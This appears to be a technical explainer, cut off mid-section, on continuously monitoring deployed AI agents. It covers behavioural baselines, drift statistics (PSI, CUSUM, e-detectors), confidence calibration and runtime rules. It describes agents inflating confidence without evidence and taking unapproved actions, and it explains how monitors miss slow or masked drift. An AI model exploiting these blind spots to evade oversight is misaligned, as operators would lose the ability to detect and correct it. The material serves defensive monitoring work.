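# Continuous monitoring of AI agents against behavioural baselines, and detecting confidence that rises without evidence

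## What is monitored: behaviour, confidence and evidence

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on their results. The model itself only produces text. Software called the harness turns some of that text into tool calls, such as searching a file, querying a database or running a program. It then feeds the results back to the model and repeats this until the task ends. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and look after computer systems, often with nobody watching each step.

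Operators normally test an agent before deploying it. Continuous monitoring means automatically checking every output or run after deployment. The checks described here look for an agent that moves away from the behaviour its operator approved, or that grows more confident in a conclusion without new evidence.

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. OpenAI's definition stresses tasks done independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own processes and tool use (Lassiter and Bent, 2026, *Defining AI Agents*). Neither definition is as useful for monitoring as the remark in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together. The operator approved a model plus its instructions, tools and settings, and any of these can change.

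### What a trace contains

A trace is the ordered record of a run: instructions, messages, tool calls, tool results and final output. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A booking agent may report at the end of its trace that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

Suppose an online shop stops taking payments and an agent has the job of finding out why. Its trace might look like this:

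| Step | Entry in the trace | New observation? | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction: find the cause of the outage | – | – |
| 2 | The agent reads the shop's log, which shows database queries timing out, and names the database as the likely cause | Yes | 60% |
| 3 | The agent reads the same log again; the lines are the same | No | – |
| 4 | The agent summarises its own notes | No | – |
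| 5 | Final report: the database caused the outage | No | 90% |

The timeouts could come from a broken database, a bad network link to a healthy database, or a new release of the shop's software that opens too many connections. The log doesn't show which, so 60% confidence that the database is broken may be reasonable at step 2. Nothing after that step helps to identify the cause, but the final report gives 90%, and an engineer who reads only that report may well restart the database.

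### Why behaviour changes when the model does not

An agent's behaviour can change even when its model's weights, the numbers produced by training, stay the same, because behaviour also depends on everything the harness gives the model as input. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the best-documented case, which involved three changes to the company's coding agent in spring 2026.

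On March 4 Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium to cut long waits. Users complained that it seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on April 7. On March 26 it shipped an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices, and Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every task) limiting text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

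Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and at first neither its internal use nor its tests reproduced the faults. However, according to InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls found that the agent had moved from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, so the audit is better evidence that a change shows up in session traces than of what caused it.

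An agent can get worse even if its operator changes nothing, because the cause may lie with the model's provider. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes intermittently worse responses in August and early September of that year to three bugs in the company's infrastructure.

Tools, data and tasks change too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure how far an agent's success rate falls when a tool returns its fields in a different order, when an interface renames a parameter, or when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". None of these changes alters what the task requires, so a robust agent would do about as well as before. An agent's behaviour can also change within a single long run, because old tool results and notes fill the context, the text that the model takes in at each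 step, and the next action depends on all of it.

### Baseline and drift

A behavioural baseline is a description of how an agent is expected to behave, which a monitor compares with new behaviour. Operators can learn it from past runs or write it as rules, such as "never restart a production database without approval". Behavioural drift is a lasting departure from the baseline, within one long run or across many runs.

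The word "lasting" is needed because agents vary from run to run even when nothing has changed. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, whose chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. One failure is therefore weak evidence of a change. Anthropic's remedy is to continuously run a fixed set of tasks that the agent used to pass almost every time, so that a falling score stands out.

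Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes learning a baseline from the first 20 interactions in a workflow. Each later window of 50 interactions gets a combined score on twelve measures, including which tools the agent picks, in what order, and with what parameters. The monitor detects drift when the score stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. All of Rath's results come from simulated workflows, so they illustrate how one might build such a monitor but don't show how often real agents drift. The design is also weak if the agent is already misbehaving in its first 20 interactions, because the misbehaviour then becomes the norm.

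There is no standard baseline. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of over 250 participants in three workshops for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its list of the field's open gaps includes how to set baselines and how to set the thresholds at which a deviation should trigger a review. Deciding how large a deviation justifies an alarm is partly a statistical problem.

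A behavioural baseline may not flag the run in the outage example. Rabanser and colleagues compare two runs by edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Suppose a typical good run is "read log, read database metrics, summarise, report", and the run in the table is "read log, read log, summarise, report". One substitution in four actions gives a distance of 0.25, which may be well within ordinary variation. If the monitor records only the type of each action, both runs become "read, read, summarise, report" and the distance is zero.

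The agent's tool use therefore looks normal even though its confidence has risen 30 points without new evidence. Conversely, an agent that starts editing configuration files before reading any logs has departed from its baseline, even if its stated confidence is modest and well founded. To catch both failures, an operator needs one check that compares actions with the baseline and another that compares each change in confidence with the evidence received since the agent last stated its confidence.

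### Confidence, calibration and evidence

Confidence is the probability that a given claim is true, either stated by the agent or measured from its outputs. In the outage, the claim is "the database caused this". Many studies use a different claim, "I will complete this task", which is easier to score but gives an engineer less information about any particular finding.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: claims held at 80% turn out true about 80% of the time. Two scores are in common use. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and truth:

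Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the confidence in claim i, and yᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better. If the database turns out to be healthy, the agent's 90% scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, while the earlier 60% scores 0.36. If the database was at fault, 90% scores 0.01 and 60% scores 0.16, so the inflated figure does better in that one case. But suppose the database is to blame in six out of ten outages with this kind of log. Over many such outages, reporting 60% each time gives an average of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, while reporting 90% gives a worse average of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. Statisticians call a score proper if, on average, no other report scores better than the true probability.

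Expected calibration error groups claims into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin:

Expected calibration error = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of claims in bin b. If an agent makes 20 diagnoses, ten at 60% confidence and ten at 90%, and six in each group are correct, the 60% bin has no gap and the 90% bin has a gap of 0.30. The error is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15.

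An agent could bring that error down to zero by saying 60% every time, which would be honest and of no help in telling good diagnoses from bad ones. For that reason Rabanser and colleagues also measure discrimination: among all pairs of one success and one failure, the share in which the success had the higher confidence. (They subtract the Brier score and the calibration error from 1, so in their results higher is better.)

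Agents can greatly overestimate their chance of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate this chance before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. If 77% is the average of their predictions, their expected calibration error is at least 0.55.

Both scores need many claims with known answers, so neither can be used to judge a single jump from 60% to 90% while the shop is still down. If the database does prove to be at fault, the 90% will score well even though the agent had no better grounds for it than for the 60%. Monitoring must therefore also cover evidence, meaning a new observation, or a check that others can repeat, that bears on whether a claim is true. The database's performance figures or a test query from another machine would count, but a second copy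 of the same log lines or the agent's summary of what it already believed would not.

Unsupported confidence drift is a change in confidence, usually a rise, that no new evidence in the trace explains. A rise in confidence is not necessarily a fault. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the desired behaviour when each turn adds useful information. It can also be unclear whether evidence is new, since a second reading may reveal a line that the agent had overlooked. In that case, the line is in the trace and the agent can cite it. A formal test has to use probability theory to decide such cases.

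Some tool results deserve more trust than others. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that web search and similar tools made agents severely overconfident, which they attributed to noise in the retrieved text. Verification tools, such as a code interpreter, could reduce the miscalibration. A monitor that only counts new observations would give both kinds of result the same weight.

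### Three ways to obtain a confidence figure

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is for the harness to prompt it for a number from 0 to 100, with or without some reasoning first. This works with any model and takes little compute, but the number is generated text like the rest of the model's output.

Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question repeatedly, say 20 times, and take the share of answers that agree. If 12 of 20 samples name the database, confidence is 60%. This requires generating 20 answers instead of one. The result also reflects whatever is already in the context. Once the agent's notes name the database as the cause, most new samples will probably repeat it.

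The remaining way is to read the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token, or piece of text. The tester shows the model its own answer, offers only the replies "True" and "False", and reads off the probability of "True", written P(True). This requires access to the model's probabilities, which an operator who rents a model may not have. Zhang and colleagues add a variant, P(Sufficient), in which the tester asks whether the information so far establishes the answer as the only correct one. That wording suits the outage better, because a guess about the database can be right before the log contains enough evidence to rule out the network.

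The gap between a model's measured confidence and its accuracy depends heavily on how confidence is measured. On a twenty-questions game with the small Llama 3.1 model, Zhang and colleagues found an average gap of 68 percentage points for plain asking, 69 for P(True), 41 for P(Sufficient) and 18 for repeated sampling. Repeated sampling is not a safe default, though, because its gap was 57 points with the larger Llama model on a city-guessing game. These models are from 2024 and the exact figures will not carry over to current ones, but a monitor's operator should keep to one method, or a change of method will look like a change in the agent.

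*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses the whole trace of an agent's run to estimate the chance that the run will succeed, drawing on features such as how uncertain the agent was in the early steps and how its confidence changed between steps.

### Four moments for a check

Some checks run before the agent acts. If the agent proposes to restart a database, for example, the harness holds the command until a check has passed. Only a check at this point can prevent the harm entirely, and it has to be quick. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) describes each step as a choice between trusting the next action, abstaining, and handing over to a person. That choice requires a usable confidence figure at every step. Hathidara cut a small agent's expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 in a simulated household environment by training the agent on how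 its runs ended.

During a run, the check reads the trace as it grows. In the outage example, it could compare the agent's 90% confidence with its earlier 60%, find no new observation between them, and send the agent back to get figures from the database itself before an engineer acts on the report.

**After a run**, the whole trace is available and there is time for a slower check, perhaps by a model judge (a language model that grades another model's work). This requires deciding when a run is over. The monitoring company Datadog treats a trace as complete after three minutes without new entries and leaves later entries out of the evaluation. If an agent waits four minutes for a slow database test, the evaluation could therefore miss its best evidence.

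In a periodic audit, reviewers, often from outside the operating team, examine a sample of runs at fixed intervals. They may not review the outage until weeks later, or at all if it isn't in their sample. But by the time of the audit, engineers usually know what caused each outage, so reviewers can calculate calibration over many cases, which nobody could do while the shop was down.

Practitioners disagree about where monitoring ends and auditing begins. In workshops reported by Rao and colleagues, participants asked how the two differed, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Here, continuous monitoring means automatic checks on every run or output, not just a sample. These checks can happen before an action, during a run or soon after it.

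## The statistics of comparing behaviour with a baseline

Factories have used statistical methods since the 1920s to distinguish lasting changes in their products from ordinary variation. With some adjustments, the same methods can be applied to AI agents.

As a numerical example of these methods, suppose the company hosting the online shop runs the same agent for all its customers, and the agent writes 2,000 reports a day.

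### Building a baseline

A baseline starts with a choice of features, which are quantities that software can compute for every run. The share of calls going to each tool, the number of steps per task and the rate of refusals can be read directly from the trace with almost no computation. Rath adds the length of outputs and the share of interactions in which a person had to step in. The rate of unsupported claims, the share of outputs with a claim that nothing in the trace supports, is a better guide to whether engineers can rely on the agent's reports. It takes more work to measure, because a person or a model judge has to read each output alongside its trace, and either can make mistakes.

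Combining all the features into one score can hide a serious change. Rath's score is a weighted average of twelve measures, each between 0 and 1, and no measure has a weight above 0.10. If the measure of human intervention fell from 1 to 0 while the other eleven stayed at 1, the score would fall only to 0.93, above the alarm level of 0.75. Tracking each feature separately avoids this problem but creates more chances for a false alarm.

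The operator also needs a separate baseline for each type of task. Diagnosing an outage takes different tools from repairing a configuration file, so an average over both wouldn't describe either task well. Banks take the same precaution in credit scoring, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). They can build a separate model for each customer segment if the segments are distinct and there is enough data.

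The reference period is the stretch of past behaviour that counts as normal. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* advises operators to cover peak and off-peak hours and seasonal variation. It adds that performance in production may differ from the criteria the system met before release, so test results are a poor substitute for production data.

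The period must also be long enough. If 10 of the first 500 outputs contain an unsupported claim, the estimated rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%. After 10,000 outputs at the same rate, it narrows to 1.7% to 2.3%. The hosting company would reach 10,000 outputs in five days, although those days may not include a weekend.

Someone should check the reference runs for faults before accepting them as normal. The monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) learns its baseline only from healthy runs. It also needs recalibrating for each deployment, so an operator can't simply copy a baseline from one agent to another.

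### Fixed and rolling baselines

A fixed baseline keeps the same reference period until someone replaces it. It becomes outdated as customers, tools and tasks change, and eventually the monitor flags differences that nobody minds. A rolling baseline updates the reference period regularly, for instance by comparing each week with the four weeks before it. This keeps the baseline current, but slow drift becomes part of it, so the monitor can miss the change.

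Suppose the rate of unsupported claims starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points every week, reaching 6% after 40 weeks. Each week's rate is only 0.25 points above the average for the previous four weeks. A monitor that flags a one-point rise over this rolling baseline will almost certainly not flag the increase, even though the rate triples. With a baseline fixed at 2%, the difference reaches one point after ten weeks.

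An operator can run both, using the rolling baseline for sudden changes and the fixed one for slow drift. The fixed baseline should change only when the operator deliberately changes the agent, for example by installing a new model, and someone has reviewed the new behaviour. Old baselines are also worth keeping, because a series of small changes, each acceptable compared with the last, can add up to an agent that nobody would have approved at the start.

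### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far a set of shares has moved. Banks use it to check whether their current customers still resemble the people whose records they used to build a credit-scoring model. The formula is:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose that the agent's tool calls have shifted as follows:

| Tool | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new/old) | Product |
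|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | 70% | 55% | −0.15 | −0.241 | 0.036 |
| Query the database | 25% | 30% | +0.05 | +0.182 | 0.009 |
| Edit configuration | 5% | 15% | +0.10 | +1.099 | 0.110 |
| Total | | | | | 0.155 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no product is negative and changes in opposite directions can't cancel. The index is zero only if every share stays the same. About 70% of the total in this example comes from the rarest tool, whose share tripled. That may be useful for monitoring, since this tool can also do the most damage.

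According to du Pisanie and colleagues, a common rule of thumb treats a value below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change and anything higher as a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper limit at 0.2. A value of 0.155 is a small change under both rules, but 0.22 is small under the first and substantial under the second. These limits are conventions and were not derived from the harm a change in an agent might do.

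Other measures can give a different verdict on the same data. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose one based on effect sizes, which divides each change in share by the standard deviation of a single observation and takes an average that gives common categories more weight. They suggest treating a value above 0.1 as practically significant. For the tool shares above, the value is 0.28, so the change is clearly significant by this rule even though it is "small" by another. They also suggest the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares for each category. Here it is 85%, and it is easy to explain without logarithms.

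The limits also don't depend on the amount of data. With few observations, PSI can be large by chance. In a window of 50 independent tool calls, an unchanged agent has about an 8% chance of never using a tool whose normal share is 5%. The tool's new share is then zero, which makes PSI infinite. Operators can avoid this by merging rare categories or using longer windows.

If the operator replaces the rule of thumb with a significance test, the opposite problem arises on large samples. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a group whose share moves from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000. A standard test rejects the hypothesis that nothing changed, with a p-value of 0.15%, although few people would care about half a percentage point. A monitor therefore needs to report both the size of a change and how likely chance alone would be to produce it.

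Even a large and well-measured change may have nothing to do with the agent. Suppose that the agent does two types of task and uses its tools in the same proportions on each type as it always has:

| Tool | Diagnosing outages | Repairing configuration | Old mix: 80% diagnosis | New mix: 30% diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | 76% | 46% | 70% | 55% |
| Query the database | 23% | 33% | 25% | 30% |
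| Edit configuration | 1% | 21% | 5% | 15% |

The mix is the proportion of all tool calls that belong to each type of task. The last two columns show the same shares as before, so PSI is again 0.155. The agent behaves exactly as it did, but customers now send it more repairs. PSI is zero when calculated separately for each type of task.

A change in the mix of tasks can also hide a fault. If the agent gets worse at repairs while easy diagnoses become more common, the overall rate of unsupported claims may not change. Du Pisanie and colleagues simulate a similar case in banking, where two customer characteristics change but the average predicted risk stays about the same.

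The index also cannot distinguish a change in behaviour from a change in measurement. If an update to the harness starts logging every retry as a separate call, tool shares will move even though the agent is doing nothing different. A PSI alarm is a reason to look at the traces, but switching an agent off on that basis alone would be a mistake.

### Deriving the CUSUM alarm

PSI compares two batches of data, so the operator has to wait for the second batch. A running alarm updates after every output. The simplest kind looks only at the latest observation, which works for large, sudden changes. Bourazas explains in *SPC slides 7* that ignoring recent history throws away useful information, and that adding up evidence over time finds a small, lasting shift much faster.

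The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a method for detecting a change in a rate quickly. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. If 2% of an agent's outputs normally contain an unsupported claim, for example, an operator could use CUSUM to find out quickly if the rate rises to 6%.

The monitor scores each output by how much more likely it would be at the higher rate than at the normal one. An output with an unsupported claim is 0.06/0.02 = 3 times as likely, and an output without one is 0.94/0.98 ≈ 0.96 times as likely. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition:

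- an output with an unsupported claim adds ln(0.06/0.02) ≈ +1.0986
- an output without one adds ln(0.94/0.98) ≈ −0.0417

The monitor keeps a running sum of these scores and resets it to zero whenever it would become negative:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + score of output n)

The alarm sounds when Sₙ reaches a threshold. A short stretch of outputs might look like this:

| Event | Change | Sum |
|---|---|---|
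| Start | – | 0 |
| One clean output | −0.04 | 0 (the floor) |
| One unsupported claim | +1.10 | 1.10 |
| Ten clean outputs | −0.42 | 0.68 |
| One unsupported claim | +1.10 | 1.78 |
| Fifty clean outputs | −2.08 | 0 (the floor) |

About 26 clean outputs cancel one unsupported claim. At the normal rate, there are 49 clean outputs for each unsupported claim, so the sum keeps returning to zero. At 6%, there are only about 16, so the sum climbs.

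The floor at zero stops good behaviour in the past from hiding bad behaviour now. Without it, the sum would fall by an average of about 38 a day at the normal rate and reach about −1,100 after a month. If the rate then rose to 6%, the sum would take about three weeks to return to zero.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold determines how often false alarms occur. Statisticians measure this by the average run length, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines as the expected number of observations before an alarm if no change ever occurs. A threshold of ln(10,000) ≈ 9.21 guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 outputs.

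The proof, from *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022), is easiest to follow as a series of bets. A gambler stakes a new dollar before every output and leaves all earlier winnings on the table. Each unsupported claim triples the money on the table, and each clean output multiplies it by 0.94/0.98. At the normal rate of 2%, these bets are fair because the average multiplier is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × (0.94/0.98) = 1. After n outputs, the gambler has staked n dollars and therefore holds n dollars on average.

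The CUSUM is the logarithm of the value of the most successful single stake, or zero if every stake has lost money. When the alarm sounds, that stake has grown to at least $10,000, so the gambler's total is at least $10,000 too. With fair bets, the average total equals the average number of dollars staked, even if the gambler uses past results to decide when to stop. The average number of outputs before a false alarm is therefore at least 10,000.

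At the hosting company, 10,000 outputs take only five days, and false alarms that frequent would soon annoy the engineers. But the guarantee is loose, and Shin and colleagues warn that this threshold may be very conservative for CUSUM. If the normal rate is exactly 2%, the sum rises above zero about once every 108 outputs, and fewer than one in 4,800 of those rises reaches the threshold before the sum returns to zero. The true average between false alarms is therefore above 500,000 outputs, or more than eight months. An operator who trusts the 2% figure could lower the threshold to about 5.25 and still average at least 10,000 outputs between false alarms.

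### How long the alarm takes

Once the rate has risen to 6%, the average output adds

0.06 × 1.0986 − 0.94 × 0.0417 ≈ 0.0267

to the sum. Climbing from zero to 9.21 at that speed takes roughly 9.21/0.0267, or 344 outputs. At 2,000 outputs a day, that is about four hours. The lower threshold of 5.25 would cut the delay to about 200 outputs.

The average gain of 0.0267 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rates, a standard measure of how quickly one can tell from data which of two distributions produced them. Doubling the guaranteed run length before a false alarm raises the threshold by ln 2, which at this gain adds only 26 outputs to the delay. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. A CUSUM designed for a rise from 2% to 3% gains only 0.0022 per output, so with the same threshold it needs about 4,200 outputs, or two days.

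Lorden's *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (1971) showed that simple rules of this kind come close to the best possible performance when false alarms are rare. His measure of delay assumes that the change comes at the worst moment, after the least helpful sequence of earlier outputs. For CUSUM, the worst moment is when the sum is at zero, which is also the starting point for the 344 outputs. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure if the operator knows both distributions.

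Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove a more general limit in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*. As the required run length γ becomes very large, no detector can have a delay much below ln(γ) divided by the divergence. This limit is only approximate at ordinary values of γ, which is why the lower threshold can give a delay shorter than 344 outputs. Still, no algorithm can quickly detect a small change in a rare event, so an operator who wants faster alarms needs more data or a more informative feature.

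### Comparing the monitor with an audit

Quarterly audits are 90 days apart, so if the change is equally likely to happen at any time, the next audit comes 45 days later on average. The agent writes 90,000 outputs in that time. With unsupported claims in 6% of outputs instead of 2%, about 3,600 more outputs than usual contain one, even if the audit never misses a change and reports its findings at once.

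| Check | Average wait | Outputs meanwhile | Extra outputs with unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM after every output | 4 hours | 344 | 14 |
| Daily automatic test | 12 hours | 1,000 | 40 |
| Weekly automatic test | 3.5 days | 7,000 | 280 |
| 90-day audit | 45 days | 90,000 | 3,600 |

Replacing a quarterly audit with a daily test removes nearly 99% of the extra unsupported claims, and checking every output instead of testing daily removes only another 26. For this kind of fault, how often the check runs matters far more than whether it is called "continuous". Checking every output is still essential where one bad action, such as deleting a database, can do serious harm, because even the first occurrence is too many.

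The daily test's average wait of half a day holds only if the test catches a change on the day it happens. To do that, it needs enough bad outputs that day to exceed its limit. At the normal rate, the hosting company expects 40 unsupported claims a day, with a standard deviation of about 6. If the test raises an alarm at 65, a change in the last seven or eight hours of the day will usually go unnoticed until the following evening, and the average wait rises to about 19 hours.

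The daily test is much worse at finding small changes. If the rate rises to only 2.5%, the expected count is 50, and a count of 65 or more occurs on roughly 2% of days, so detection takes over a month on average. A CUSUM designed for that rate would take about eight days, because it accumulates evidence across days.

Real audits usually examine a sample, which adds to their delay. Suppose that auditors read 100 recent outputs and object if six or more contain an unsupported claim. They will wrongly object to an unchanged agent only about 1.5% of the time. But if the rate of outputs with unsupported claims has risen to 6%, they will miss the change 44% of the time, and each miss delays detection by another 90 days. The average wait becomes about 116 days.

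The volume of outputs also limits what a monitor can do. If an agent produces only 20 outputs a day, collecting 344 takes 17 days, however often the software runs. The operator of such an agent may do better to have people read every output closely. With any check, the time until someone acts on the alarm adds to the delay.

### When the assumptions fail

Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* sets out the classical problem, in which observations are independent and come from one known distribution before the change and another known distribution afterwards. The delay calculation relies on these assumptions and on outputs being labelled without error as containing unsupported claims or not. None of these conditions holds exactly for an agent.

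**Labelling errors** make a change harder to detect. Suppose that a model judge catches 80% of the outputs with unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 6.5% of outputs at the normal rate and 9.5% after the change, so a tripling of the true rate appears as a rise of less than half. With the same threshold, a CUSUM designed for these two flagged rates needs about 1,400 outputs, or 17 hours, to detect the change. If the operator keeps the original scores, which don't allow for the judge's errors, the sum climbs even when nothing has changed, and a false alarm occurs about every 280 outputs. The judge's error rates must also stay constant, since a new version of the judge could change the flagged rate by itself.

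The monitor can also miss a shift smaller than the one it was designed to detect. With scores designed for a rise to 6%, the sum tends to climb only if the true rate of unsupported claims exceeds about 3.7%. If the rate rises by half, from 2% to 3%, the sum still tends to fall, and an alarm depends on unsupported claims clustering by chance. A larger shift than expected is less of a problem. If the rate rises to 20%, the same monitor raises an alarm after about 50 outputs.

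An error in the baseline has the opposite effect. If the true normal rate is 4%, the sum drifts upwards in everyday operation and false alarms become routine. An error nearly that large would not be unusual with a reference period of 500 outputs. The operator can protect against it by assuming only that the normal rate is no higher than some limit, a case covered by the results of Ram and Ramdas. For a limit of 3%, their formula gives a delay of about 760 outputs in detecting a rise to 6%, compared with 344 for a baseline of exactly 2%.

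Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, instead fixes the delay that the user will tolerate for a given change and then makes false alarms as rare as possible. This may suit operators who know how much damage they can accept but are less sure what normal behaviour looks like.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Outputs from the same run share a context, so one misleading web page can produce several unsupported claims. Nine in a row are enough to take the sum from zero past the threshold, although the agent has not changed. One remedy is to count each run once, according to whether it contains any unsupported claim. Unsupported claims in different runs can still have a common cause, such as a network fault that affects many customers at once.

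*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for a change in how each new output depends on those before it, instead of treating outputs as independent. But an alarm alone doesn't identify which part of the system changed.

In practice, these problems can make a monitor miss most drift. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a CUSUM rule developed on one model detected only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with a second model and 1 of 18 with a third. This was partly because the rule averaged over 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, even though the first scheduled change came at turn 34.

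### E-detectors

Newer methods keep the guarantee on false alarms while assuming less about the data. Shin and colleagues define an e-detector as a running score that is never negative and that, as long as nothing has changed, has an average value at any stopping time no greater than the average number of observations so far. The gambler's total is an example. The argument about the bets applies to every e-detector, so raising an alarm when the score reaches 10,000 gives an average run length of at least 10,000 observations.

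The bets only need to be fair or unfavourable to the gambler at every step, given everything so far, so the outputs don't have to be independent. In the running example, the chance of an unsupported claim in the next output can vary, but it must never exceed 2%, whatever the earlier outputs were. An average of 2% is not enough, because an agent that has just read a misleading page may be well above 2% for the rest of its run. An operator should therefore set the limit high enough to cover such stretches, or count whole runs instead of single outputs.

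E-detectors also work without knowing the size of the shift. The average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so the operator can run one designed for a rise to 3%, one for 6% and one for 15%, and raise an alarm when their average reaches 10,000. If only the one for 6% responds, it has to reach 30,000 to trigger the alarm, which adds about 41 outputs to the delay. Being able to detect a rise to 3% as well seems worth the extra delay, although detecting a rise that small takes about 4,700 outputs.

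The same method works for monitoring many features. Twenty separate alarms, each with a guarantee of 10,000 outputs, could together produce up to four false alarms a day at the hosting company. Raising each threshold from ln(10,000) to ln(200,000) restores the guarantee for all twenty combined. A CUSUM for the rise to 6% then takes about 456 outputs to detect it, instead of 344.

Shin and colleagues demonstrate the method on basketball results, which fit no standard distribution. They used the points difference in each Cleveland Cavaliers game from the 2010–11 season onwards and assumed only that no difference would exceed 80 points. The baseline was an average difference of −1 or worse. With a guaranteed run length of 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, their e-detector signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned. A model judge's scores from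 0 to 100 are also bounded and of unknown distribution, so an operator could treat them the same way.

A long average run length can conceal frequent early false alarms. Suppose a detector has a 50% chance of raising a false alarm at the first output and otherwise raises one at output 20,000. Its average run length is just over 10,000, yet half of its users get a false alarm immediately. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that e-detectors can't behave like this. With a threshold of b, the probability of a false alarm within the first t outputs is at most t/b. For the hosting company, this risk is at most 2,000/10,000, or 20%, on the first day and below 1% in the first hour.

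Nobody can write down the distribution of an agent's normal free-text reports. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that classical methods often set their thresholds by assuming a simple or known baseline distribution, which is impractical for the inputs and outputs of generative AI. It uses betting methods to look for changes in such data directly. These methods need weaker statistical assumptions, but they don't correct a judge's mistakes or determine whether a change is harmful.

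### Written rules and runtime verification

Some requirements don't need a learned baseline, because the operator can write them down. Runtime verification checks a system's events against rules in a formal language while the system runs. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes it as a safeguard around language models. The checker monitors only what the model does, so nobody has to understand the model's internal reasoning. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments of its own.

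For example, a checker for the rule "never restart a production database without approval" has two states, "not approved" and "approved", and starts in "not approved". An engineer's approval moves it to "approved", and a restart moves it back, so each approval covers one restart. If the agent requests a restart while the state is "not approved", the request breaks the rule and the harness can block it. The detection delay is zero, and there is no reference period or threshold to choose. Rules can also govern the order of events, such as requiring the agent to read the logs before editing any configuration file.

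A learned baseline can't offer that certainty, but rules cover only the problems someone anticipated. They also handle rates poorly. A rule that bans all unsupported claims would produce 40 violations a day at the hosting company before anything had changed. The operator could feed those violations into a CUSUM, but the rule would then become one more feature with a learned baseline.

Writing the rules is difficult too. Without a deadline, a checker can't detect a violation of a requirement such as "the agent must eventually close every ticket", because the agent might still close the ticket later. Approval given in a meeting must be recorded as an event that the checker can read. Language models can help translate requirements from ordinary English into formal rules, but Ferrando warns that subtle translation errors could undermine the guarantee, so someone has to validate the result.

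A checker can also estimate whether an agent is about to break a rule. Ferrando describes Pro2Guard, which models an agent's behaviour as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them and calculates the chance of reaching an unsafe state. This gives an earlier warning, but it depends on probabilities that may become outdated, as any baseline can.

A written rule could also catch the unsupported rise in confidence in the outage example, by allowing stated confidence in a cause to rise only after a tool result that differs from all earlier ones. But the rule would still let an agent raise its confidence after looking up something irrelevant, or even after finding evidence against its conclusion. A better rule would have to specify how much a given result should change the agent's confidence, and in which direction.

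## Tests of behaviour monitors on recorded and simulated runs

The easiest way to test a monitor is to replay recorded runs. The tester labels each run acceptable or unacceptable, then feeds it to the monitor one step at a time so the monitor can't use later steps. The detection rate is the share of unacceptable runs that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable runs that it flags. The runs in the tests below come from benchmarks and simulations, not from operators' live services.

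### Predicting a violation before it happens

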